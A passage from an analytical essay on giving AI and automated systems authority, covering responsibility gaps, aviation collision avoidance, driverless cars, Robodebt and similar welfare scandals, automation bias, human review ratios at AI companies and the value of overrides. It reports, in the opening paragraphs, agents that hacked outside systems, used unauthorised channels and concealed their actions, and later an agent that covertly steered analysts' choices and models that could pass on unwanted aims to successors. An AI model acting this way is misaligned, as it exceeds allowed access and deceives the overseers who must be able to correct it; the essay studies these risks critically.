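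His example supports the narrower claim that the algorithms selected posts no manager had selected, which a printing press could never do. But they were working toward a goal that Facebook had given them, as Wiener's bottle factory was, and Facebook could have changed that goal. Calling the algorithms agents describes how the decisions came about, though it does not follow that they share the blame. Bryson would object that blaming them lets the company off too lightly.

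The attack on Hugging Face could also lend some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI had given highly capable agents more access than their exercises required and had not monitored them well enough to notice what they were doing. Another commenter on Cotra's essay asked why the company had not run the tests on machines with no internet connection. With stricter limits, the same agents with the same aims might have done little harm outside OpenAI. The weakness of the argument is that safeguards that depend on an organisation's care will sometimes fail. OpenAI failed to contain its models even though it knew they could hack and had strong commercial reasons to contain them.

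Narayanan and Kapoor present their view partly as a description of AI and partly as advice on how to treat it. The advice remains sound, because people who give a system few permissions and watch it closely can usually keep it a tool. But the description fits some systems much better than others. A program that can only score mammograms is clearly a tool. An agent that spends days on a goal, assigns work to others and conceals what it has done acts more like a bad employee, even if it is not conscious.

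An AI system becomes less like a tool when people hand it authority, because governing requires wide permissions and the freedom to act without a supervisor approving each decision. The argument that AI is only a tool is therefore a poor reason to put it in charge, even though it is a good reason to use it.

### Who answers for the harm

If an AI system causes harm that nobody ordered, it may be unclear who is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are usually responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can foresee what it will learn, and the machine itself cannot be held responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what they do.

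One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they cannot foresee the result. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park does not know whom it will bite, but he knows enough to be at fault. Matthias's argument is strongest when a machine does something of a kind nobody had reason to expect, and each published incident makes such cases rarer, because developers can no longer claim that such behaviour is unimaginable. According to a company presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. OpenAI had a warning if it knew this before July, and if it did not know, one can ask whether it should have been looking.

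Legal liability often does not depend on fault. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products even if it took every reasonable precaution, and a European Union directive extends this rule to software from December 2026. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled on a case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

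Compensation fills only part of the gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci pointed out in 2021 that the person who pays for harm need not be the one who deserves blame for it or has to explain it to the public. An airline can refund a passenger without anyone having done wrong. When a government wrongly accuses thousands of parents of fraud, they want their money back, but they also want to know who made the decision and to see that person lose office.

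Some people have suggested making the machine itself legally responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous robots. Bryson, with the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, objected that companies could then pass their liabilities to machines that own little and cannot suffer punishment. This objection holds even if AI systems have aims fully independent of their makers. A fine deters a company because its owners would rather keep the money, and nobody has shown that a fine would deter a model.

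John Danaher worries about algocracy, or rule by algorithm, but he argued in 2022 that a responsibility gap, where nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does, can sometimes be welcome. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will do something terrible whatever she chooses, and letting a machine decide could spare her the guilt. This may be humane for the doctor, but the principle is dangerous when applied to politicians, because voters don't know whom to vote out if they can't blame anyone for a decision. Politicians also face terrible choices, and they would often be glad to escape blame.

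Giving a system authority over major government decisions would make the gap much wider. A court can order a company to pay for repairs to another company's servers, but no payment would make up for a war. If the system started one, ministers might truthfully say that they had not chosen it, and the company that built the system might truthfully say that it had not foreseen it. A law could prevent this by naming, before the system starts work, one official who must answer for everything it does, even what she could not have prevented, though few people would accept that job without the power to overrule the system.

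## What happened where machines were already given authority

Governments and companies already let machines make some decisions. Airline pilots get instructions from software on whether to climb or descend when two aircraft are about to collide, and benefit agencies have let programs decide whom to accuse of fraud. Most of these systems follow fixed rules and are not AI. They are still useful evidence, because someone who wrongly loses her income to an automated decision needs a person who can reverse it, whether or not the system uses AI.

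### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners have carried a traffic collision avoidance system, or TCAS, since the early 1990s. About once a second, it sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose equipment replies with their altitude. TCAS works out the distance from the time the reply takes, then divides it by the speed at which the aircraft are approaching each other to get the time until they meet. Two aircraft 10 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres a second have 25 seconds left. At about this point, the systems on the two aircraft exchange messages, then order one crew to climb and the other to descend.

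On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both planes, then instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Seventeen months earlier, the same kind of conflict between a controller and TCAS had led to a near miss over Japan that injured about 100 people.

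International rules had not made clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when their instructions conflicted. They now require pilots to follow TCAS. It has more recent information than the controller and has already coordinated with the other aircraft, and the controller cannot see its instructions. European safety studies estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

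TCAS has very narrow authority. It decides only whether the aircraft should climb or descend, usually for less than a minute, and the crew then returns to the assigned altitude. It does not order manoeuvres close to the ground. When a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, TCAS had warned the jet's crew but had not told them to climb or descend.

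### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has the longest public record of driving without a human at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles this way. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

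These percentages depend on the human baseline. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues calculate it from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo used, leaving out motorways. Because some neighbourhoods have more crashes than others, they weight each area by how much Waymo drives there. They also raise the human rate of injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police.

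The last step raises the human baseline from about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles to 3.77, but it has much less effect on the conclusion. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is about 74 per cent lower than even the uncorrected human rate.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, have checked Waymo's claims independently. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial incidents to the federal government, so the researchers read the reports and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers.

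| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Insurers' study, police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | not covered |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

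The two studies differ most on San Francisco and Austin, but they cover different periods and count different crashes. The insurers' figures include minor damage such as a dented door, which Waymo's injury figures leave out, and the insurers' data included few crashes in Austin. IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes overall, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Both comparisons are with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or in an old car. They show that Waymo's cars are safer than the driving they replace, but not that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo also acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had only about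 three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Nobody can make these calculations for Waymo's competitors, because the law does not require them to publish their mileage.

A low crash rate can also hide faults that have not yet hurt anyone. In late 2025 the Austin school district counted about twenty times that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, some after an update meant to prevent this. Waymo recalled the software.

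In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, partly because Cruise had not been open with officials about the dragging. The state could do this without understanding the software because it had video of what the car had done and the power to take it off the road.

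### Robodebt

Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, known as Robodebt, began as a pilot in 2015 and ran at full scale from 2016 to November 2019. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight because their payments depended on it. The program used simple arithmetic to check these reports. It divided each person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. If this was more than they had reported, it calculated a debt.

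Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The program spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly, counting A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when she earned nothing, and she receives a request to repay money. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that may be several years old. Officials had previously used a difference between averaged and reported income only as a reason to investigate, often by asking the employer.

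The government demanded about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report. The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be lawful, and from 2017 tribunal members ruled that it was not. The government accepted defeat in the cases that people won and did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on the method. It kept using the same calculation for everybody else for almost three years, and stopped only when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

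### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly between 2005 and 2019. Under its strict reading of the law, a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could force a family to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many lost their homes or jobs. The authorities also took some of their children into care, though researchers disagree about how often the debts were the reason.

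In this case the authority did use machine learning. From 2013 a model trained on past applications gave each new one a risk score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that not having Dutch citizenship raised the score, and that the official who reviewed a high-scoring application had no information about the reason for its score. However, the model only selected people for checks. Officials made the accusations, lawmakers wrote the harsh rules, and some families were in trouble before the model existed, so a perfectly fair model would have spread the injustice more evenly but not ended it.

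The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019. Parents could appeal throughout, but the judges thought the law left them no room to help. The cabinet resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won an election two months later and stayed in office.

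### MiDAS in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, used fixed rules to decide whether people had cheated on unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it often did so with no human review. The program compared what claimants and employers had reported. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over several months, the same mistake that Australia made later. When it found a difference, it sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked, and treated the lack of a reply within ten days as evidence of fraud. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, and collected the debt from people's wages and tax refunds.

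The state later reviewed its own cases. MiDAS had made about 40,000 findings of fraud without any human involvement, and about 85 per cent of them were wrong. An employee had taken some part in about 22,600 other cases, and about 44 per cent of those were also wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but involving an employee did not solve the problem.

Michigan ended the fully automatic findings in 2015, after less than two years, but repaying people took much longer. The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017. Its supreme court did not rule until 2022 that victims could sue for damages, and some victims went bankrupt before a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in 2024.

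These governments all kept the right to appeal, but they gave their systems authority without a working way to contest it. In Michigan, people often never received the accusation against them. In Australia, a successful appeal did not change the calculation, and in the Netherlands, the courts applied the rule that was causing the harm.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a program called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement and would make government tenders free of corruption. Diella had been answering questions and helping people obtain documents on the government's website since January. It appeared on a screen in parliament as a woman in traditional dress and gave a speech while opposition members threw water bottles.

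The legal change was much smaller. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human politician held whatever authority came with the title. Under Albanian law, public bodies award contracts, and losing bidders can appeal to a procurement commission. In October Rama said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament. By late 2026 there seemed to be no documented case of Diella awarding a contract on its own authority.

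Diella therefore provides almost no evidence about whether AI can govern well, but it shows how a government can claim a machine's impartiality while its officials keep control of the machine. In December 2025 a court put the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest during an investigation into rigged tenders. The investigation does not establish her guilt, but if Diella ever chooses between bidders, they will have a reason to bribe whoever writes its instructions.

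### Why people approve what the machine proposes

Governments usually promise to prevent another Robodebt by keeping a human in the loop. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens this safeguard.

In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested students in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and all had gauges that they knew were completely reliable. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, describes a later test at Volvo in which almost 30 per cent of people let a partly automated car drive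 straight into an object on the road.

Experience gives people only limited protection against being misled by a machine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's rating. When that rating was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent, and the most experienced radiologists' fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. The Transmitter describes another study, in which the 6 most skilled of 50 mammogram readers became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a computer aid.

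People may check an aid less carefully over time if it works well. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people relied more and more on systems that simply gave them answers, and that this reliance later made them miss even obvious errors. This is a serious problem for human supervision of an excellent system, because people get less practice at noticing mistakes as the mistakes become rarer.

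Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's judgement in place of one's own. In early 2026 they reported three experiments in which 1,372 people answered questions designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, compared with working without a chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five, and using it made people more confident even when they were mistaken. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done made them reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers, but did not remove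 the effect.

Most people care little about a puzzle in an online experiment, and trusting a chatbot that is usually right saves effort. But professionals do something similar with the kind of work they normally do, which makes the results more worrying.

### The trial of covertly steered choices

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that people at AI companies may still sign off on important decisions without using their own judgement. They cite *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic published in October 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts with experience in working out causes from data used Anthropic's Claude Code agent to advise an invented farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advice programme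 for farms.

Each analyst had to make four choices between two reasonable methods, such as whether to measure a farm's productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, a coin flip determined which method the agent would argue for, and the analysts were not told this. The agent could try to persuade them, but it was instructed not to distort the data and to change its position if the evidence went the other way.

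The analysts chose the agent's method 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected without any influence. The result would be the same if the agent had decided 72 per cent of the choices and a coin toss the rest. The rate ranged from 81 to 92 per cent across the four choices, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them, but only 6 per cent of the time when it agreed.

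Afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain their choices, but only 15 per cent said it came from the agent. Just over half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. If an auditor had asked the analysts whether they had thought for themselves, their answers would have been sincere but misleading.

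The trial has important limits. Both methods were reasonable, so accepting the agent's choice was not a mistake, and the researchers had given the agents stronger preferences than they would normally show. The agents had less influence on the final recommendation, by which point the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended it, compared with 36 per cent when it did not, and with only 50 people this difference could be due to chance. The agents also seemed useful. Only 3 of the 50 analysts who used them made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to work without one, although those 11 had less experience on average.

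People may be harder to steer when the choice is about what they value. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to decide how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT and some with another person. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give. If this holds more widely, voters might resist an AI system that told them to care less about the poor, but not notice if it chose a measure of poverty that counted fewer people as poor.

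### Not enough people to check

Lack of time limits human review even when reviewers have no automation bias. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and people review about 50 of them. Human oversight of agents at Anthropic therefore depends mostly on other software.

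A government could test whether its reviewers pay attention instead of assuming that they do. American airport security software sometimes adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray to test whether the screener notices. Pistillo and colleagues suggest slipping deliberately flawed proposals among those that an AI company's managers review, and publishing the share of the flawed ones that the managers reject. A benefit agency could do the same with invented fraud cases. If its staff approved most of the false accusations, that would show that their approval meant little.

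### The moral crumple zone

An official who approves hundreds of decisions a day without time to examine them gives the public little protection, but can still be blamed when one goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued in 2019 that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This differs from the responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame, because the operator takes the blame despite having had too little control to deserve all of it.

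In March 2018 a self-driving test car from Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the crash but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had disabled the car's emergency braking during automated driving and relied on the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. It had also stopped sending a second employee in each car. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

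Vasquez was partly at fault, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had made her attention the last safeguard, even though psychologists had known for decades that people stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that rarely needs them. The controller at Überlingen was in a similar position, covering two workstations alone while technicians worked on the telephones and on equipment that would have warned him earlier. A man who had lost his family in the crash killed the controller in 2004. A Swiss court later convicted four other employees of the air traffic company of negligent homicide, which came closer to holding the people who had been in control responsible.

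FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that reviewers need information, expertise, time and institutional support, and that somebody must have the power to suspend the system. An agency can check whether it meets these conditions before it gives a program any authority. If it expects an employee to approve a fraud finding every 30 seconds, she will not have time to investigate them.

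### What separates the successes from the failures

A measurable goal helps only if it includes harm as well as benefit. Waymo's crash figures include pedestrians and people in other cars, whoever was at fault. Under Robodebt, the government measured the money it expected to recover, so false debts looked like success. In Michigan, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from a few million dollars to more than $150 million in about five years. Both benefit agencies gained money from their programs' errors, whereas an airline or taxi company loses money and customers when its software causes a crash.

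Fast feedback lets people find a fault before it harms many others. A crash is obvious within seconds, but a benefit claimant may not learn of a false accusation until the state takes her tax refund. Sometimes people never learn they lost anything. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded participants' belongings without asking for approval. Participants represented by a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did, at 4.06 compared with 4.05, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

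The successful systems did not need the usual right of appeal, because nobody can appeal against a swerve or an order to climb. Their errors leave wreckage, which investigators can study to change the design for every vehicle. When an agency's program produces a false debt, the person accused usually holds the main evidence against it, such as an old payslip. The agency therefore needs appeals to find out that its program is wrong, and it must then correct the program as well as the individual case. Denmark's tax authority calculates most people's income tax automatically, but it shows people the figures and lets them correct many online. Routine government work can suit automation if people can see and challenge the result before it hurts them.

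These conditions come from a handful of well-known cases, and other differences may also have mattered. Airline passengers have more political influence than people on unemployment benefits, and aviation had been investigating crashes for decades before TCAS arrived. But the conditions do explain why the sophistication of the technology was a poor guide to the outcome. TCAS saved lives and Robodebt did serious harm, although both applied simple rules.

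Someone also has to be responsible for errors and able to prevent them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns this responsibility before an accident happens. When an approved car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how it drives. The company behind the system is responsible instead, and the government can fine the company or withdraw its approval. Australia had no equivalent for Robodebt. Ministers said they had relied on officials, officials said they had carried out the ministers' policy, and the people who received debt notices had to prove the calculation was wrong.

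## Whether a handover can be limited or taken back

British ministers can withdraw their approval of a self-driving car because Parliament decided when software may drive and kept the power to stop it. When people hand decisions to machines one kind at a time, they might not keep such a power. For example, a bank might let software approve small loans, then larger ones, and eventually close the department that used to check them.

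### Authority that nobody decides to transfer

Jan Kulveit and colleagues call the large-scale version of this process gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or any sudden advance in what AI can do. Companies have to consider what people want partly because they need workers and customers, and governments partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines took over these roles, people would lose a protection that formal rights alone do not provide.

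A loss in one area could also make the others harder to defend. For example, companies with few employees could spend their profits lobbying for laws that favour further automation, and people without wages would have less money to oppose those laws. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity or its prospects.

Dean Ball's *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as his view and not the company's, follows the economic part of the process through one imaginary firm. The firm's AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run factories better than rival firms whose employees use AI. If people only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". Once several firms have done this, an owner who keeps people in charge loses business to them. Ball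 thinks the market might eventually serve machines' demands as much as people's, or more. He calls this future a silent consensus because he finds that many people in the technology industry expect it but rarely say so openly.

His argument holds only if people do nothing but slow the firm down. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding people made results worse when the AI system alone did better than people alone, but each experiment tested a single task, and running a company involves many. Firms also compete on more than speed. A hospital may keep its nurses because patients want them, and an insurer may refuse to cover a factory that nobody supervises.

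*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled while people were still better at some part of management, firms would have a reason to keep them. This possibility makes the final outcome less certain, but the objection is weaker against the early stages, because a firm can hand over the next task before a machine is better at everything.

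### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Ball makes the political version of the argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), also published in his newsletter as *These Parchment Barriers*. Davidson's argument about AI-enabled coups concerns the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Ball adds taxpayers, because a state could draw its revenue from data centres instead of wages and would then have little reason to bargain with its citizens, even if they still voted. The newsletter title comes from James Madison, who doubted that limits written into a constitution would restrain power on their own.

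Oil-rich states offer a partial test of what happens when a government depends less on its people. A government that lives on oil revenue needs less tax, and the political scientist Michael Ross argued in 2001 that this is one reason such governments tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011, after they tracked countries over many decades and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So losing the leverage that comes from paying taxes does not seem to be enough to end a democracy, at least where institutions are strong. But even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so these cases don't show what would happen if a government could do without taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once.

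### Klein's button

Many people might give up influence if it made them much richer. Ezra Klein based a thought experiment on this possibility in *The New York Times* on 18 October 2026. Americans can press a red button that makes China so much more advanced than the United States that they can hardly follow what is happening in science, the economy or world politics. In return, they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever, and they may no longer need to work, but they can never regain control. Klein then replaces China with AI in the scenario.

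Klein's button thought experiment sets aside the danger of hostile machines, so it is a good test of how much people value control for its own sake. But it combines the wealth with a permanent loss of control. A new medicine cures the same disease whether or not people can later take authority back from the system that designed it. The thought experiment therefore leaves open the harder choice of how much *extra* wealth would justify giving up the right to take that authority back.

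Klein thinks control will pass to AI systems through a series of small choices that each look reasonable, rather than through a single decision. Companies will delegate management to keep up with competitors, and armies will delegate battlefield decisions to become faster. In his account, nobody has a chance to refuse the handover because nobody ever considers it as a whole. He sees an everyday version in Muse, Meta's digital assistant, which had been at the top of Apple's app rankings for weeks. Muse is useful largely because people give it access to their email, calendars and bank accounts and let it act for them.

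Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, objects that Klein ties control too closely to understanding. Hardly anyone understands MRI scanners, but society controls them through licensing, regulation and liability. Fondacaro adds that people can learn from machines that surpass them. After a program defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016, professional players began to make better and more original moves, according to a study of 5.8 million moves over 71 years.

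This does not answer Harari's worry that eventually even experts will be unable to follow the system. A regulator would then have to judge the system by its results. Go players can do that because they can see who won, but the approach works better for scanners than for foreign policy.

Understanding also affects whether people can use an override well. Klein describes a test in which physicists gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems that would each take a specialist about a day. The physicists at first underestimated the best system's score. The system kept attributing some of the errors to them, and it was right, which brought its score to 98 per cent. If the physicists had overruled it, they would have replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

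### Handoff inside AI companies

AI companies are the best place to see whether competition removes people from decisions, because they have the most capable systems and employees who know how to use them. Pistillo and colleagues call the delegation of AI research and development to agents a "handoff". They consider separately how far companies have delegated the work itself, its review and the decisions about it.

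Companies have delegated most of the work. Anthropic estimates that more than 90 per cent of its research and development is at or above a level it calls "AI collaborates". At that level, agents do large parts of a task under close human direction, while people make the important choices and put the parts together. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. That figure measures how long the agents ran, and some of their output may have been useless.

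People now review only a tiny share of what agents do. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its agents' internal coding sessions went to further review. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the 100,000 records that automatic monitors flag each week, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is 0.0001 per cent or less of agent activity. Reviewing a small share can be safe, just as banks do not need employees to read every card payment. The danger depends on how much serious misbehaviour the monitors miss, which people cannot find out by reading only flagged records.

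Decision-making has changed least. According to the detailed discussion in the Apollo report, people still set the general direction of research, and senior staff still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop, such as whether to release a model. The report's summary goes further than this discussion supports, claiming that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and decisions to deploy models. The clearest sign of change is an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people's only meaningful role was to choose the direction. Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development, up from under 1 per cent six months earlier, though under human supervision.

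All these figures come from the companies, and each company chooses its own measures. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads. A company might exaggerate automation to impress investors or play it down to reassure regulators. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want an American government centre to set a common reporting standard. The direction of the change is still fairly clear, because the companies describe the same trend with different measures.

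The pressure to remove people grows as automation advances. The reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a research project takes 90 days of work and 10 days of human review. Cutting the review to one day would shorten the project by only 9 per cent. If agents then do the work 100 times faster, it takes 0.9 days, and the review takes up 10 of the remaining 10.9. Cutting the review to one day would now shorten the project by about 83 per cent, which gives a manager a much stronger reason to skip it. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions already spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for people.

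This kind of delegation could also be unusually hard to undo. If an agent with unwanted aims helped train its successor and design the successor's tests, the successor might have the same aims and pass the tests. The company could not restore control just by going back one version. It would have to find out when the fault began and which later models inherited it.

### When an override makes delegation worthwhile

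An invented example shows how much can depend on being able to take a decision back. Suppose officials in a permit office make 1,000 decisions a year and get 200 wrong, and each mistake does 1 unit of damage. A machine would get only 100 wrong, preventing 100 units of damage a year. But each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a hidden fault in the machine will do 50,000 units of damage. That adds an average of 500 units a year, so the office would lose by handing over.

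If people can notice the fault and reverse the machine's decisions in time to undo 90 per cent of the damage, the expected loss falls from 500 to 50, and handing over becomes the better choice.

| Who decides | Ordinary errors | Expected loss from a hidden fault | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Machine without an override | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Machine with an override | 100 | 50 | 150 |

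For the office to gain, the override has to recover more than 80 per cent of the damage and cost no more than 50 a year. That may not pay for many trained people to stand by, and a manager looking for savings would probably cut them, since the chance of going ten years without a fault is about 90 per cent. If the remaining staff could recover only 70 per cent of the damage, the machine would cost 250 a year on average, more than the officials did, although the accounts would show a saving every year until the fault appeared.

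People can also lose the skill they need to override a system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics adopted the system and in 22 per cent afterwards. The patients in the two periods were different, so the system may not explain the whole drop.

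The result of the invented example depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent yearly chance of a fault, which nobody would know in practice. If the true chance were below 0.2 per cent, the office would gain even without an override. By the 3/*n* rule from the bail example, the office would need about 1,500 years without a fault to establish this from experience alone.

### Many offices with the same model

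A government could not collect that experience faster by putting the machine in 1,500 offices for one year if every office used the same model. The copies would either all have the same hidden fault or all be free of it, so for this purpose they would be close to a single test.

Using the same model also changes what happens when the fault appears. To make the comparison fair, suppose officials can fail badly too. Each of 100 offices has a 1 per cent chance a year of a failure costing 50,000, whoever runs it. A government rescue team can recover 90 per cent of the damage, but in no more than five offices at once.

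If separate officials run the offices and their failures are independent, one office fails in an average year. More than five fail only about once in 2,000 years, so the team can nearly always cope. If one model runs every office, all 100 fail together in one year out of 100, and none fail in the other years. The average is still one failure a year, but the team can help only five offices, and the other 95 bear the full loss. Including ordinary errors, the expected cost per office is about 250 a year with officials and about 578 with the shared model, so the model is the worse choice even though it makes half as many ordinary errors.

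Something like this happened in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people still had to repair many of the machines by hand. The shortage of people to repair so many machines at once is the same problem the rescue team faces, although the software was not making decisions for anyone.

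Officials are not fully independent of one another either. The Dutch courts applied the same harsh rule to parent after parent, and China's grain quotas starved many regions at once. Engineers who find a fault in a shared model can correct every copy, whereas retraining thousands of officials takes years. A government could reduce the risk by using systems from different makers, adopting each new version in a few offices first, and keeping some offices under human control, which would also preserve a staff who could take over elsewhere.

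### How institutions have taken authority back

Past cases give some reason to think that a handover can be reversed. In 1984 the US Supreme Court told judges to accept a government agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The court abolished the rule in 2024 because it had come to think the rule gave agencies too much freedom. Judges could take this authority back after forty years because they had kept interpreting other laws. In Michigan, officials ended automatic fraud findings in less than two years.

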